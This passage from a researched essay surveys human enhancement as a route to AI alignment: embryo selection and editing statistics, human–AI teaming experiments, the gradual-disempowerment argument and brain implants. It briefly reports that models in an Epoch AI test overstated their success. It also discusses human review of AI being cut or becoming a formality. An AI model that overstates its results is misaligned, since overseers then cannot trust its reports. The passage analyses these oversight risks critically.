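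The company's arithmetic is consistent. Its model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families, so r is the square root of 0.19, or about 0.44. The formula then gives a gain of 7.1 points and a gap of 14.2. For five embryos it gives a gap of 10.7, and Nucleus reports 10.8.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
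| 5 | 3.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 4.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 8.0 points | 11.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10.3 points | 15.0 points |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Few couples have even ten healthy embryos, and not every transfer leads to a birth. Larger numbers would require eggs made from ordinary body cells. Making such eggs is a priority for Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Better scores would also increase the gain. In 2016, Branwen's *Embryo selection* estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 points with the scores of the time, and at most 9 with scores based on common variants.

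These are averages. Even with r at 0.44, the chosen child's IQ would typically be about 10 points above or below the prediction. The child would have roughly a three in four chance of exceeding the average for the family's embryos, compared with one in two without the test. No one has followed children born after this kind of selection. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a British health database, and such scores usually predict less well for people of other ancestries.

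Critics object to how embryo selection is marketed as well as to the science behind it. Herasight, which says that selecting embryos with its own predictor can gain 6 to 9 IQ points, has called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In September an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus hadn't shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine thinks the evidence is too weak for clinics to offer polygenic screening at all.

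A gain of 7 points is about a fifteenth of Benson-Tilsen's target. It could still matter to science if enough people used embryo selection, because small changes in an average have large effects at the extremes. If every couple in a generation chose the best of ten embryos and their children gained 7 points, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. But nearly all of them would be within the range of intelligence that already exists, and the alignment plan requires researchers beyond it.

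### Repeating the selection

Selection becomes much stronger if biologists can repeat it without waiting for children to grow up. They would make new egg-like or sperm-like cells from the best cells of each round, combine them and select again. Each round reshuffles the DNA, so variants from several ancestors can come together in one cell.

Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score itself by about 1.1 standard deviations. At that rate, raising the score by ten standard deviations would take at least nine generations, or more than two centuries for ordinary families. Benson-Tilsen estimates that biologists could achieve the same rise in a few months for very roughly $100,000, once they can make cultured cells go through meiosis (the division that produces eggs and sperm) and then keep growing. If the score correlates with IQ at one third, as assumed here, that rise would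 add about 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points. This is an enormous change, but less than half of his target of seven standard deviations, which would require raising the score by 21.

Such estimates extrapolate the scores far beyond the people whose data produced them. The formula assumes that each variant adds the same amount regardless of which other variants a person has. This works reasonably well for ordinary people, who carry a mixture. Nobody has carried nearly all the favourable variants at once, and some of them might interfere with each other or cause illness. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Benson-Tilsen's longer guide, suggests trying strong selection in animals, which would give some warning of such problems.

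He thinks epigenetics is a bigger obstacle than the scores. To produce a healthy baby, a cell needs the right epigenetic state as well as the right DNA. A skin cell and a neuron have the same DNA, but chemical marks on and around it help determine which genes are active. A fertilised egg needs a particular pattern of these marks, and some genes must be active only on the copy from the mother or only on the copy from the father. Growing a cell in a dish and putting it through several rounds of selection can leave it with the wrong marks, and the embryo may then fail or develop abnormally. Biologists don't fully know what the correct pattern is in humans or how to restore it.

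Taking whole chromosomes from natural sperm or eggs, which already have suitable marks, and assembling the best ones in a single cell could avoid part of the problem. Nobody can yet move human chromosomes intact in this way. Benson-Tilsen thinks that solving these problems would take much less effort than the Manhattan Project. His estimate should be treated cautiously, since he says that he isn't a biologist and warns against a "layman's optimism" that he has noticed in himself.

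### Editing embryos

Selection can only use variants that somebody in the pool already carries. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of a cell that will become one, so that the change reaches every part of the body and any descendants. Because editing isn't limited to variants in the pool, it could in principle raise intelligence more than the other methods here. It may also be riskier, because an edited stretch of DNA may combine neighbouring variants that have never occurred together, whereas a selected stretch has already worked in a living person.

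Earlier attempts to edit human embryos used ordinary CRISPR, which cuts both strands of the DNA. Embryos repair such cuts badly and often lose part or all of a chromosome. Base editors nick only one strand and change a single letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) describes using a base editor on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on two genes for a fetal form of haemoglobin.

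The team tested 77 cells from 13 embryos that had received the editor as a ready-made protein. In 61% of the cells both copies of PCSK9 carried the change, in 23% only one copy did, and 16% had no change. Seven of the nine embryos that the team examined cell by cell were mosaics, meaning that their cells differed at this gene. Of 25 embryos that received the protein after fertilisation, eight reached the later stages of growth in the dish. Another 19 received RNA instructions for making the editor, and all stopped developing within the first few cell divisions.

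The team also compared the damage from the two methods. After ordinary CRISPR, 17 of 48 attempts to copy the targeted DNA failed, which suggests that the DNA was missing or broken. Every base-edited sample gave a normal result, and the preprint reported no large deletions. By the time *Nature* published the work in September, some had been found. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) says they were much less common than with CRISPR, and also reports unintended changes at other sites. The published title, given in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), no longer includes the words "without chromosomal alterations". Dieter Egli of Columbia University, who led the study, concludes that doctors can't yet use the method safely.

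Other embryos gave somewhat better results in *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found no lost chromosome material at the sites they checked in 23 samples, and 12 of 28 embryos began to form blastocysts, about the usual rate. But ten of those 12 also had an unintended change three DNA letters away from the target, which happened to be harmless because it left the protein the same.

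Neither team was trying to affect intelligence, which would be far harder. One edit to PCSK9 can lower cholesterol substantially, whereas thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. If each edit succeeded on both copies in 61% of cells, independently of the others, only about one cell in 140 would have ten edits right, and making hundreds of edits in a single embryo would be hopeless. Biologists would have to edit cultured cells in stages, sequence them and keep the good ones, which brings back the epigenetic problem. Cultured cells also pick up mutations, some of which help them survive by making them more like cancer cells.

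Egli advises against editing embryos to prevent disease when a method without this risk will do. The case against editing a healthy embryo to raise intelligence is even stronger. Scientists quoted in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* worry that the United States is nevertheless becoming more accepting of editing for enhancement. American law bars federal funding for research on human embryos, and Karlík (2026) reports that Egli has instead secured money for embryo-editing research from Nucleus, a company that sells predictions of IQ.

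### Time, motives and access

The methods that might produce large gains are the slowest, because they start with a baby who then has to grow up. A child conceived today would probably not finish a doctorate until the early 2050s, though a very gifted one might be ready for research in the mid-2040s. Benson-Tilsen replies that there is probably enough time, and that delaying AGI helps only if people have a way out of the danger to work on in the meantime. His reply makes sense if a halt can last that long, but long halts are the hardest to maintain. The ones described earlier would be difficult to sustain for long enough, especially if they limited only compute.

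Carl Shulman, who had earlier studied the gains from embryo selection with Bostrom, was sceptical for this reason. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), he agreed that enhancement could help with alignment if many people had it before AGI arrived. But he expected little from the methods available by then, and he thought enhanced people could keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. AI research would go on improving the AI while the brain stayed much the same, until a partnership between the two was in effect just an AI. Enhancement would therefore have to help early, by improving people's decisions about the first AGIs. Since genetic engineering takes decades to have an effect, he considered it relevant only to plans that assume AGI is a long way off. He also doubted that adults could gain much, because many of the genes behind differences in ability act early in the brain's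 development.

Shulman assumes that AI research continues, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop it. They don't really disagree with him about what would happen without a halt. But his comment counts against proposals to enhance humans instead of slowing AI, or to do so during a pause of a year or two.

One objection to enhancement is that a very intelligent person can still have terrible aims. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs don't. Modestly enhanced people would have nearly the same brains and emotions as other people, and the cleverest people today seem to have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution. They concede that fears of a power grab are reasonable. A few very able people with ordinary human ambition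 could do a great deal of harm, especially if everyone else relied on them to design a superintelligence.

The reply is also less convincing for Benson-Tilsen's target than for their own. We can infer something from today's best scientists about people slightly more able than them, but very little about people seven standard deviations above the mean. And a newborn can't yet show altruism. Biologists might try to select for kindness or good judgement too, if they had scores for such traits, but then whoever chose the traits would have great influence over the people meant to design humanity's successors. The child could not consent to any of this, which Benson-Tilsen counts as a real disadvantage.

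Enhanced people might also speed up AI, as Sotala and Yampolskiy warned. A halt doesn't remove this risk, because they might be very good at finding the better algorithms that a hidden developer would need, and some of them would probably disagree with the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that enhancement research could itself help AI developers, because a partial understanding of how brains store thoughts might be useful to them before it helped anyone else. If the halt also restricted AI research, enhanced people would have less opportunity to speed up AI, but inspectors would have to monitor people more intelligent than themselves.

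Access would be unequal at first. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford, and Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the start of life. An advantage of 5 to 7 points is smaller than the ordinary difference between two siblings, but one of 50 points could create something like the divided scientific world in Chiang's story. Benson-Tilsen expects stronger methods to make access more equal, because clinics could accept a smaller effect in exchange for a lower price. That would require companies to pass on the savings or governments to pay, and the scores would have to work equally well for all ancestries.

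The alignment plan doesn't require wide access to enhancement. A few thousand enhanced researchers might be enough, and enhancing only them would be quicker and easier to supervise. But it would also be unequal by design, since most people would depend on a group they had no chance of joining.

### What enhanced children would inherit

Like other children, an enhanced child would be helpless for years. She would learn to speak, ideally from people who loved her, and would find out from other children what happens when she cheats at a game. She would therefore have the bodily needs, unwritten knowledge and years of argument with her elders that machine heirs might lack.

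Benson-Tilsen considers brain emulation riskier for a related reason. Its engineers would have to fill in many details by trial and error, whereas a child develops through ordinary biology and an ordinary childhood. Genetic enhancement leaves most of that in place, so there is good reason to think it would preserve inheritance. It would also leave direction to humans, though perhaps to very few of them, and comprehension would depend on whether enhanced people kept explaining their work to others.

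An unusual programme could easily deprive these children of an ordinary childhood. If they know that adults created them to save the world, and grow up mainly with others like them, they might feel little attachment to everyone else. Growing up in normal families would reduce that risk, though their training would suffer somewhat. Schooling would also be difficult. A child who finished the school syllabus at eight would soon outpace most human teachers, and her parents would be tempted to give her an AI tutor. She might then get much of her knowledge, and perhaps some of her values, from a machine. If AI development were halted, the tutor would at least be no more capable than the models people had already spent years studying.

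## People working with AI as a tool or partner

Adults can extend their own thinking now by working with AI, without the surgery that brain implants require or the wait for a genetically enhanced generation. A person asks a question, the AI proposes answers, the person selects and corrects them, and the cycle repeats.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) is an early plan for such partnerships. Engelbart wanted to increase people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes and solve it. Because his aim included understanding, a machine that only delivered solutions would not meet it.

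Douglas Engelbart imagined an architect working at a large screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect marks out an excavation in a hillside and the clerk draws it. The architect enters the thickness of the floor and the height of the walls, looks at the result and moves the whole building about five feet. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision. He stores his reasoning with the design so that a builder or another architect can follow it later and add notes.

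Engelbart thought that people extend their natural abilities with tools, language, methods and training, and that an improvement in one would lead to improvements in the others. Giving someone a better computer would therefore achieve little if they kept their old way of working. He proposed starting with computer programmers and using each gain in effectiveness to pursue the next.

Unlike Engelbart's clerk, which only draws and calculates, language models can suggest ideas. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal, describes how a researcher could use them without handing over control. It recommends "base models", which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Their output draws on a great deal of knowledge but drifts off the subject, so the researcher has to supply the purpose. With a tool called Loom, she asks for several continuations of a document, which appear as branches of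 a tree. She follows the promising branches, prunes the rest and asks for more.

A company that sells a chatbot needs even its worst answers to be acceptable, but a researcher who throws most answers away cares only about the best ones. If each continuation a model writes has a one in twenty chance of containing an excellent idea, she has a 64% chance of getting at least one from twenty continuations and a 95% chance from sixty. This works only if she recognises the excellent idea.

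The proposal aimed to speed up alignment research without building autonomous agents. It describes the person as "the only one steering", which is a little too strong. The model also influences where the work goes, because a researcher can only choose among the ideas it offers unless she writes her own. The proposal is more realistic about its risks, acknowledging that most of its evidence was anecdotal, that AI developers could use the same tools, and that people would be tempted to record the researcher's choices and train a machine to make them. Since then, the industry has mostly built the agents the proposal was meant to avoid.

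### Three stages, at different times in different fields

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar divide the transition in each field into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though it may help them a little. In the "cyborg period", people and AI have different strengths, and a team of both outperforms either alone. In the AI period, AI outperforms people, whose contribution becomes negligible or harmful. Some fields may skip the cyborg period, and others may never reach the AI period. In 2023 Kulveit and Hadshar placed programming, visual art and trading in the cyborg period, chess and Go in the AI period, and running a company in the human period.

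The order in which AI changes different fields could matter a great deal. If AI made people much better at negotiating before it made them better at AI research, governments might use it to agree on limits on AI. If AI research changed first, they would have less time to reach an agreement.

Chess has been through all three stages. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than skill at chess, much as Engelbart would have expected. But in a similar tournament in 2017, a chess program playing alone came first and the best team that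 included a person came third.

One tournament can't date the change precisely, but it suggests that human help kept improving machine play for ten to twenty years after a machine first beat the champion. Results from correspondence chess, in which players may use programs and take days over a move, are consistent with this. Nearly all games between its leading players now end in draws, so a skilled person has little room to add anything.

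Simple arithmetic explains why human help stops being useful. Suppose an AI is right in a fraction a of cases and a person has the final say. She corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of its right ones. Together they are right in

a + (1 − a)c − as

of cases, so she improves on the AI only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). When the AI is right 73% of the time, she must be about 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 90% she must be nine times as likely, and at 99% ninety-nine times. Someone whose judgement stays the same will therefore go from helping to hindering as the AI improves.

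### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores usually vary). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

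The average combines very different cases. Where people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed either one alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one research team illustrate this difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
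| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people changed four more of the machine's answers in every hundred from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more in every hundred than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Creative tasks often combine an idea, which a person may supply, with routine work that a machine can do at least as well.

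In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so the analysis mostly shows that asking people to approve or overrule a machine works badly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the same 74 papers and finds that most gave participants little opportunity to learn when they could rely on the AI. Pairs seemed to do better when participants found out afterwards whether they had been right. When participants got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the pair tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with performance losses, perhaps because a fluent explanation is persuasive whether or not the answer is right. The re-analysis compares different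 studies, so other differences between them could explain these results.

Another objection is that most of these experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's leading models, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, since few studies had tested the AI by itself. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though no one has shown that the division of labour was the cause.

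The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the AI systems in it are probably at least a year old. Later models are stronger, so if the pattern in the earlier results holds, a person's corrections would be less useful.

The average result doesn't hold in every trial. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard formula recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. This team scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, one without the person and one without the language model. Demand was identical in each comparison, so it can't explain the gain. One possible reason is that people notice when conditions have changed in a way that the formula doesn't cover.

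*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also reports a gain. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on their own unaided results, even on questions the model couldn't solve alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. A conversation with a model can help someone understand a problem even when the model's own solution is wrong. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people might have found fewer questions where they could help a newer model.

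In face matching, a person decides whether two photographs show the same individual. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments in which people did this with advice from an AI. The people did not become more accurate than the AI in any of these experiments. Face matching is a narrow task that the AI is good at, and conversation between the person and the AI adds little.

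### Diagnosing patients and inventing methods

Two tests from October 2026 suggest that the stages may unfold differently in two kinds of expert work. In the first, Microsoft's MAI-DxO worked through medical cases step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the system, which acts as a panel of AI doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests, argue and weigh the cost of each test. Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

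The doctors were generalists, but hospitals would normally give such hard cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun to study that with a Boston hospital. The figures also don't show how well doctors do when they use the system. By the earlier arithmetic, a doctor with the final say over a system that is right 83% of the time must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one to avoid lowering its accuracy. Generalists who solve 36% of such cases probably can't do that.

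Another way to combine doctors and AI, besides letting the doctor overrule the machine, is to pool their opinions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and machines, covering over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of several doctors and several AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and machines made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. A weaker member can improve such a group if its errors are different enough, but the advantage of mixing them will shrink if machines become so accurate that few errors are left to cancel.

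In the second test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a training method. Human researchers had recently published one in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes, but the models had never seen it. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best effort achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and they tended to overstate their success.

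This suggests that people still contribute a lot when the task is to find a new idea rather than recognise a known disease. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human method was a published success and most human attempts at new methods also fail, and it covers only one invention. But Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet replace its staff.

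AI research as a whole is nonetheless changing quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work, while Claude handles the incremental steps between major changes of approach.

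That percentage is compatible with Epoch AI's result if the few decisions left to people include the most important ones. Choosing to try a completely new training method counts as one decision, and so does choosing which minor setting to test next. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the 5% of decisions people make determine most of the research's direction or are just the ones nobody has got round to automating.

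### How competition can remove people

In the experiments, AI did some jobs better alone than with people, which gives employers an ordinary reason to remove people from those jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence as AI replaces people in this way, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people power, even when no one intends it, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors. Once an organisation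 no longer needs people, it has less reason to look after them, and they have fewer ways to make it do so.

Losses in one area then weaken people in the others, even if no AI rebels and no one wants the result. Companies that employ almost nobody can still lobby for laws that suit them. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages may pay less attention to its citizens, as some governments that depend on oil revenue do. Machines may also write most of what people read about these changes.

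Faster AI puts more pressure on a firm to cut human review, because review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI agent finishes a piece of engineering in one hour and a person takes nine hours to check it. A rival that cuts the check to one hour finishes in two hours instead of ten, and so works five times as fast. Before the agent arrived, when the engineering took 90 hours and the check also took nine, the same cut would have saved less than a tenth of the time.

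One reply is that obedient AI would also help people to resist. A citizen could ask her assistant which laws threaten her interests and have it negotiate with other people's assistants. This could help a lot, especially if AI improves cooperation early. But obedient assistants will also help their owners win the race, and the largest companies will have the most assistants. The reply works best if people use their assistants to agree on common rules.

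Another reply, in support of Hanson's idea that humanity could retire on its property, is that pensioners no longer work but own property, vote and have considerable influence over governments. But those governments still depend on human officials, police and taxpayers, many of them the pensioners' own children, so the comparison doesn't show that property and votes would protect people if hardly anyone were needed.

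Societies have also restrained competition before. Legislators banned child labour even though it lowered employers' costs. The ban held because inspectors could see who was working in a factory. A law that requires human review is harder to enforce, because an inspector can check that someone signed a form but not whether she thought about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* identifies a plausible pressure rather than an inevitable outcome, and what happens will depend partly on whether people can tell if reviewers have real control or are only signing forms.

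### When approval becomes a formality

People can direct work without doing all of it themselves. Engelbart's architect leaves the geometry to the clerk and keeps control of the building. A patient can accept a machine's diagnosis and still decide whether a few more months of life are worth a painful treatment. That decision depends on what she values, and a more accurate diagnosis helps her make it. She stays in charge as long as she decides what the treatment is for and could get a different one if she wanted something different.

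Researchers and AI agents produced *AutoAnalysis* together. The researchers chose the question and fixed the rules in advance. AI agents then screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, about 0.2% of the records screened and 7% of the papers finally included. A second AI, from a different model family, checked more. The researchers directed the work but read little of the evidence behind it.

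A rough measure of how much a person contributes is the information in her choices. If she picks one of eight plans and was equally likely to pick any of them, she contributes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of eight. If she only approves or rejects a plan, and approves a fraction p of them, she contributes on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits each time. That is one bit if she approves half the plans and about 0.08 if she approves 99 in every 100. A low figure doesn't prove that her approval is empty, because the one plan she rejects may be the one that would have killed someone. For the same reason, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if she catches the worst mistakes.

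An organisation can test whether a person who approves a machine's plans is really judging them by slipping faulty plans in among the real ones. If she approves the faulty plans about as often as the sound ones, her approval is a formality. The likely causes are that she has too little time, can't follow the reasoning, or fears blame for overruling the machine.

In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) expects people to defer to machines more as life becomes more complex and machines get better at solving problems in ways people can't follow. He proposes tools that leave the conclusion to the person. A doctor would state her own suspicion first, and the AI would list the evidence for and against it instead of announcing a diagnosis and defending it. She would probably stay more alert and understand more. But if the machine is much better at diagnosis, some patients may do worse under this approach,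 so it seems best suited to decisions that involve conflicting aims or missing information.

In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish between a tool and a true enhancement. A calculator gives people the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. They describe two kinds of AI adviser on moral questions. One works out the best action from values the user has stated, and the other asks questions that make the user think harder. The first could be very convenient, but the user would have to keep checking that she still held the values she had stated. The second leaves more of the work to her, and she may discover that she had stated her values badly.

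People also need a way to keep working if they refuse the machine's advice. Hospitals could pay doctors to practise diagnosing without it, ideally on past or simulated cases, where mistakes can't hurt anyone.

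## Connecting brains to computers

However well a doctor works with an AI system, she still has to type or speak to it and read what comes back. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, considers this exchange far too slow. Bownds (2025), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, passes on a magazine's account of what Musk calls the "bandwidth problem", which is that people can't speak or write fast enough to express all that they think and feel. Musk's argument for merging with machines runs roughly as follows:

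1. People exchange information with computers slowly, because fingers and mouths are slow.
2. As AI improves, people who communicate this slowly will fall behind it.
3. An implant connecting the brain directly to a computer would raise the rate.
4. With a fast enough link, AI would become part of a person's own mind, so people could keep up with it and its aims would be theirs.

The last step is supposed to bring both extra ability and shared aims, but a faster link might bring only the ability. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav quotes the writer Tim Urban's explanation of how the aims would come to be shared. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not that her limbic system, the older part of the brain involved in appetite and emotion, is hungry. Musk expects that when an AI linked to someone's brain solves a problem, she will likewise feel that she solved it herself. That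 describes how merging might feel, but it doesn't explain what would make the AI care about what she cares about.

Sam Altman of OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He counted anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot as merging, and thought it had begun because people already take direction from their phones. Without a merge, he thought, humans might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* replies that even the outcome Altman hopes for would be the end of humanity as a species. His argument also leaves out people who don't merge, who could face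 the same conflict with merged people if those were far more capable.

Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, in a personal capacity, with neuroscientists and other entrepreneurs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the lab's purpose is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Its first funding, made public in January 2026, was $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* reports a valuation of about $850 million. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that such a device is as important as AGI because it would help people imagine and understand more. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues similarly that people will struggle to keep their "collective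 grasp on the world" unless they fuse with machines. Both express a hope for better comprehension, which is harder to provide than speed.

### How an implant works

To fit a Neuralink device, a surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews thin threads into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up the brief electrical pulses that nearby neurons use to signal. The company's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023). Vance's magazine story *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. Before his operation in January 2024, he worked a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Now he moves the cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

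A computer has to learn which patterns of pulses go with which intentions. For speech, the patient tries to say known sentences while the electrodes record. *A Lost Voice Regained* describes a system built at the University of California, Davis, in which a neural network turns the recordings into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Software then generates the 100 most likely sentences, and language models help to rank them. A synthesiser reads out the top-ranked sentence in a voice based on recordings made before the patient fell ill.

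The ranking works because most sequences of sounds make no sense. If the recordings can't separate "bat" from "pat", the word "baseball" nearby will usually decide it. But this makes part of the output a guess about what people tend to say. A wrong guess may be fluent, so a listener might not notice that "can" has replaced "can't".

A device writes to the nervous system by stimulating neurons so that they fire. The most advanced one for sight, a chip called PRIMA, works in the eye rather than the brain. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) reports that PRIMA restores some vision to people with macular degeneration and is already available in Germany. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a vision trial as upcoming and reports that the company has put a visual implant in a blind cat. Nobody has yet used an implant to write a fact or an idea into someone's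 brain.

Merge Labs wants to reach far more of the brain than electrodes can, without pushing anything into it. Electrodes record only from nearby neurons, and today's go at most a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound travels many centimetres and can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre, though a cube of cortex that size still holds a few dozen neurons. The founders would add proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. They haven't explained how they would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes they would use gene therapy, but notes that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

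### What patients can do so far

By January 2026 Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials, up from 12 the previous September, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (2026). Most of the publicity has gone to people moving cursors, but the company is also running a speech study. It is an early feasibility study with places for six participants and began in October 2025, according to the registry entry in ClinicalTrialsFinder's *VOICE*.

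Neuralink announced its first speech results on 28 October 2026. In the first week, one participant with ALS, which gradually destroys the ability to move and speak, produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with a word error rate of 5.8%. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the study mainly measures harm from the device or surgery over twelve months and treats speech as a secondary outcome. Neuralink has not published a full paper or said what kind of task the participant did. If he was copying sentences from a screen, free conversation might be slower or less accurate.

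University teams had already reached similar speeds. 江流川 (2026) notes in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, a comparison of the main speech implants, that a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in 2023. A Stanford team reached 62 the same year, with 23.8% of words wrong. At the University of California, Davis, Casey Harrell, who has ALS, averaged about 32 words a minute. But Yehya reported in 2024 that the system got 97.5% of his words right over 84 sessions in 32 weeks.

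Harrell's later results are the best evidence that such an implant can be part of ordinary life. In June 2026 the Davis team reported that he had used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, producing more than 180,000 sentences. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his family can start and stop the device without a researcher present, and that he works full time. The 99% figure comes from sentences the researchers prompted. Still, he used the device for more than six hours a day on average, and sustaining that for 19 months is much harder than getting the device to work well for a week.

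All of these devices restore abilities that people had lost, and none lets anyone speak or move a cursor better than a healthy person can. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, says that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so the devices that restore speech now would eventually lead to new abilities. There is reason to doubt this for speech, because the devices decode a patient's attempt to say each word. They can't produce a word before the patient attempts it, and a healthy person's attempt already produces the word.

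### Whether the link or the brain is slow
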